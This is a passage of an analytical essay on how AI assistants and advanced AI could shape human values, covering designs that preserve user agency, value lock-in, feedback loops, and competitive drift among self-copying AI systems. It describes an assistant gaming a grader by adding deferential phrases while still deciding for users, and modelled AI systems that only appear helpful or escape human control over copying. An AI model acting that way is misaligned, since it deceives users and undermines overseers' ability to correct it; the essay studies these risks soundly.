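Sharma and his colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, remember what users say they value, and learn from long-term outcomes as well as immediate ratings. In their test of the preference model, an answer that made a decision for the user counted as disempowering. The alternatives were to refuse, to point her back to her own values, or to ask whether she wanted the AI to decide. Asking seems best in ordinary cases, because it lets her delegate if she wants to. In a crisis, they say, an assistant should put the user's immediate safety before her empowerment.

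Their test also shows how such a design could fail. The grading model sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those grades could learn to add the phrase while still making the user's decisions. This would be another case of proxy substitution, because the assistant would be rewarded for polite wording rather than for respecting the user's judgement.

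Reflective questions may not be enough, even when they are sincere. Fan cites a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who got specific directions had almost three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect, and a combination of the two worked best. Beginners often don't know what to do with an open question. An assistant that answers every request with "what do you think?" might formally preserve a person's agency but leave her as stuck as before.

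The more promising designs ask people to do some of the work and then help them with it. The tutor that offered hints and the AI that commented on people's attempts at empathy both did this. In the quarrel between the sisters, an assistant could ask the user what she wants to happen, describe how the argument might look to her sister, and help her improve a message she has drafted. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that people keep a sense of ownership over work they create with AI if they control its main ideas.

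Users could also choose how much help they want before they need it. A student might ask at the start of term for hints only, and have the assistant wait a day before accepting any change to that instruction. This raises the same question as Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order fast food, which is whether the earlier or the later request should count. A delay is less heavy-handed than a refusal, though, because the student can still change the instruction, just not on impulse.

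The evidence for these designs so far comes mainly from education. Fan proposes larger trials that randomly vary whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. With users' consent, researchers would link records of their AI use to tests they take without AI. Researchers would also need to record who drops out, because a student who finds the hints tiresome can get the answer from another company's assistant.

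## The long run: whether human values would be fixed, drift or improve

Trials of AI assistants last for months at most, but some writers worry about what machines could do to human values over centuries. One set of values might become dominant and never be replaced. Competition might favour whatever values spread fastest, without anyone choosing the result. Or people might use new technology to develop better values, as they sometimes have before.

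### How AI could preserve one set of values

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody can revise it. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty made Confucianism its official doctrine, which then shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. But Confucianism kept changing, because every generation had to learn it from teachers who disagreed about what it meant. MacAskill thinks AI could remove this source of change because software doesn't have to age or die. A ruler could hand power to a system with the same goals, and the system could copy itself indefinitely.

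Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue this more fully in *AGI and lock-in*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. They argue that it would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Preserving the values is the easier part. Suppose an archive keeps nine copies of a document that sets out a regime's values, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in any year. Every year the archive compares the copies and corrects any that differ from the majority. It can lose the original only if at least five copies become corrupt in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of this is about

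126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.000000012,

or once in roughly 80 million years. A flaw in the software that compares the copies could spoil all nine at once, however. The regime would also need to apply its document to cases that the authors never imagined. It could store an AI system that understands the document and start a fresh copy for each new case, so that the interpretation wouldn't drift either.

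Enforcing the values is harder. Regimes usually lose power because leaders die, officials stop believing, soldiers disobey or foreigners invade. Loyal AI officials and soldiers could remove the internal threats, but the regime would still have to be strong enough to defend itself against all outside powers.

The argument shows that lock-in may be feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in "most important century"*, Cold Takes). The argument also depends on machines that reliably pursue the aims people give them, so progress on alignment would make lock-in easier.

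### Lock-in that nobody intends

Values might also become fixed by accident. Suppose a woman half believes that a certain diet cures migraines, and says so to an AI assistant. The company trains its next model on her conversation and many like it, and she later reads in the new model's answer that people find the diet helpful. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it is based partly on what she told the assistant.

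Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity, and the people keep gathering honest but imprecise evidence. Each person gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂ compared with her own, and the AI gives each person's a weight of λ₁. When the AI passes on one unit of confidence, each person takes up λ₂ of it, and the AI later takes back λ₁ of that from each of them. The amount that returns to the AI is

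(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If each round trip multiplies the echo by 0.9, the echo fades, and only 35% of it is left after ten trips. If the factor is 1.1, the echo grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten trips and eventually outweighs the new evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth when the factor is above 1. In their numerical tests, the group became certain of a false answer. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

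That makes lock-in look almost inevitable for an assistant with millions of users, but only if the weight the AI gives each user doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. If the AI averages their opinions instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the formula reduces to λ₂, so lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. Their model also concerns a question with a correct answer, and evidence moves everyone toward that answer. Some questions of value may have no such answer, and then there might be little to counteract even weak feedback between the AI and its users.

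They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by a small language model. The agents held opinions on four subjects from a Reddit debating forum, and in every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had been given all their opinions. On each subject, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This illustrates how the loop could work, but the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, and real people also learn from events.

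The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model, and on their main measure the trend in variety bent downward at all three. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version contributed. When they followed the most active users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

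Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. They measured what people wrote about, and someone can ask only about abortion for a month and still care about other things. People may also have used a new version more for certain tasks because it was better at them. A loss of variety is much weaker than lock-in, which would require people to keep their views even after seeing good evidence against them.

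### Drift under competition

If no regime or feedback loop fixes people's values, competition may decide which ones survive, even if nobody changes their mind. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined a future population that includes digital minds able to copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on music, friendship and jokes, while others spend everything on making more copies. If the two groups start out equal in number, and the first grows by 2% a year and the second by 3%, the second will outnumber the first by about 17,000 to one after a thousand years.

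Bostrom thought that only a single authority with no serious rivals could reliably prevent such an outcome. This remedy is uncomfortable because a regime would need the same kind of authority to lock in its values.

Selection might instead favour machines that help people. Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examined when this would be true. In its model, an AI system either spends a share c of its resources on a service to people or uses everything to copy itself. In each cycle of training and deployment, a failure, such as a fault in shared hardware, hits every system in the same family at once with probability p.

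In the simplest version, only people can repair the systems, and they repair only those that have helped them. If a share f of a family helps, its growth is proportional to f after a failure and to 1 − cf at other times. Its long-run growth therefore depends on

p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf),

which is highest when f = p/c. If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a system's resources, selection favours a family in which 20% of systems help. A family that never helps dies out at the first failure, and one that always helps grows too slowly in between. Helping people works like insurance, although the systems need not plan or understand any of this.

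The insurance is fragile. With the same figures, selection favours not helping if people are less than about 86% accurate in directing repairs to the systems that helped. The same happens, however accurate people are, once the systems can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can. People may also stop checking which systems helped, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still share the benefits. The most hopeful result is that selection favours systems that always help if people give helpful systems enough extra resources in normal times to make up for the disadvantage of helping.

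Some help may still be too little for people to thrive. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, selection came to favour enough help within ten human generations in only 52% of runs. The outcomes differed only because the timing of failures varied by chance. Of the two runs that Lo and Zhao describe in detail, people did better in the one with more early failures, because those failures slowed the machines' growth.

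Punishing unhelpful systems has limits too. In another of their examples, a penalty that removes between 12% and 56% of a system's copies favours systems that really help. A harsher penalty favours systems that only look helpful, because helpful systems are still sometimes penalised by mistake. If people later lose control over which systems get copied, the helpful ones may not last. If helping leaves a system with 5% fewer copies each cycle, the number of always-helpful systems falls by about 92% relative to selfish ones over a human generation of 50 cycles, unless people still reward them.

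Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They treat checking AI systems as a trait that people inherit, but a government could hire inspectors and pay them from taxes. For now, companies also choose which AI models to copy and can retrain the ones they dislike. More fundamentally, Lo and Zhao measure benefit to people by the growth of the human population, which can continue even after people lose everything their ancestors cared about. By the same measure, a technology that helped people have the small families they wanted would count as harmful.

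### When technology improves morality

Many people think contraception changed morality for the better. Danaher and Sætra argue in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) that technology affects how people make moral decisions, relate to each other and perceive situations. It can add options, make decisions easier or harder, or make new relationships possible.

The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, did all of these. A woman could prevent pregnancy without her partner's cooperation, and a couple could put off marriage without abstaining from sex or running a high risk of having a child. In 2002 the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that as American states gave young unmarried women access to the pill, more of them entered professions such as law and medicine, and they married later. Attitudes to sex before marriage and to women's careers changed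 in the same years, although feminism and economic growth surely contributed. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, by Steinert and several co-authors, examines four historical episodes of radical moral change and finds that technology contributed through several mechanisms.

Technology alone does not determine what people learn from it. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts shape technology's effects, and gives "reproductive autonomy" as an example. Someone with that concept sees contraception as the user's own choice. Governments have also seen it as a way to control population growth. During India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials pressured millions of men into sterilisation.

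Wider acceptance of artificial contraception let many women pursue both an education and a marriage, which they already valued, while those who objected to the pill could refuse it. That is a better reason to call the change an improvement than majority acceptance alone, since the Catholic Church still condemns artificial contraception.

AI might likewise let people live by values they previously lacked the means to act on. But the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in a 2015 article that new technology can cause *moral deskilling*. She thinks moral judgement is partly a skill, which people acquire by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. For example, a carer whose software has always chosen her visits may never learn to tell when a quiet client wants company. Vallor allowed that technology could also improve moral skills, depending on how people design and use it.

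The history of contraception offers limited reassurance, because the pill gave people more decisions to make, while the care home's software takes decisions away. The evidence on deskilling is also limited, since the experiments with programmers and students measured technical skills and support Vallor's worry about moral skill only by analogy. If she is right, though, the loss of moral skill would be especially serious in the long run, because people need it to recognise when a new value is better than an old one.

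### What makes a change in values subordination

Almost everyone alive in 1800 would find some of our values shocking, and we are mostly glad that values have changed since then. So anyone who objects to machines because they may change our values must explain what distinguishes a bad change from ordinary historical change.

She could ask whether the people who held the old values would have approved. This is close to judging an assistant by what its user wanted at the start, but it compares generations instead of one person's earlier and later selves. The test would rule out most indoctrination, but it would also have given slaveholders a veto over the abolition of slavery. It is also too permissive in some cases, since fanatics may approve of a plan to make their grandchildren fanatics. She could ask instead what the earlier people would have approved if they had been wiser and better informed,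 as coherent extrapolated volition does, but then someone has to decide what counts as wiser.

Asking the people who hold the new values is a worse test, because the change itself can shape their answers, just as the news app could shape the preferences it was judged by. A regime that had locked in its values and raised everyone to love them would pass. A change that nobody should object to can also fail. For example, a man who loses his faith after years of honest reading may wish he had never opened the books.

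The remaining approach is to judge the change by how it came about. People should have been able to hear the case against it, refuse it without punishment, and reverse it later if they regretted it. The acceptance of contraception in most democracies roughly meets this standard, since people argued about it openly and could decline to use it. The regime that everybody loves does not, because its citizens have no way to reverse the change.

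*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people are permanently disempowered when they have no realistic way to regain their influence, even if they remain prosperous. Handing decisions to AI is not enough by itself, because people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

This test has its own problems. People need values to decide what makes a process fair, and a strict religious community may think it unfair to expose children to every objection to their faith. Some of the best changes also came about by force. The United States abolished slavery through a civil war, and few people now want abolition to remain open to revision. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. Competition can also make a whole process hard to reverse even when each step looks open to revision, because each company may be free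 to reverse a harmful step but, like the owner of the hammer company, unable to afford to do so alone.

Even so, a fair and reversible process seems the best of the three standards, because people who apply it wrongly can still notice and correct the mistake. On this view, a change subordinates people's values to the extent that machines, or those who control them, bypassed people's judgement to produce it or left people no realistic way to reverse it, and how far the new values differ from the old ones matters much less.

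### Values for people who don't exist yet

The same standard applies to values that people deliberately build into machines. Suppose Butler's readers had built powerful machines in 1863 and aligned them perfectly with respectable English opinion. The machines would have enforced a law under which a wife's earnings belonged to her husband. People at the time might have called this a success, but their great-grandchildren, unable to stop the machines, would have had their own values overridden. We probably have similar blind spots, perhaps about animals, that are hard for us to identify.

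Any system that makes decisions has to favour some results over others, so developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving values out. They also cannot consult people who have not been born. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not rule the living. A government could require that the principles behind a powerful AI system lapse unless people vote to renew them. But voters who had grown up with assistants trained on those principles might renew them without much thought. The votes would mean more if people also met other ideas, from rival systems, books and neighbours who live differently.

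Leaving values open to revision also has risks. A later generation might bring back slavery or lock in its own values. To prevent lock-in permanently, people today would have to fix at least one rule, that no generation may make its values permanent. That rule would itself be a permanent value imposed on people who can't object. It is easier to defend than most such rules, though, because it only stops later generations from imposing permanent values on those who come after them.
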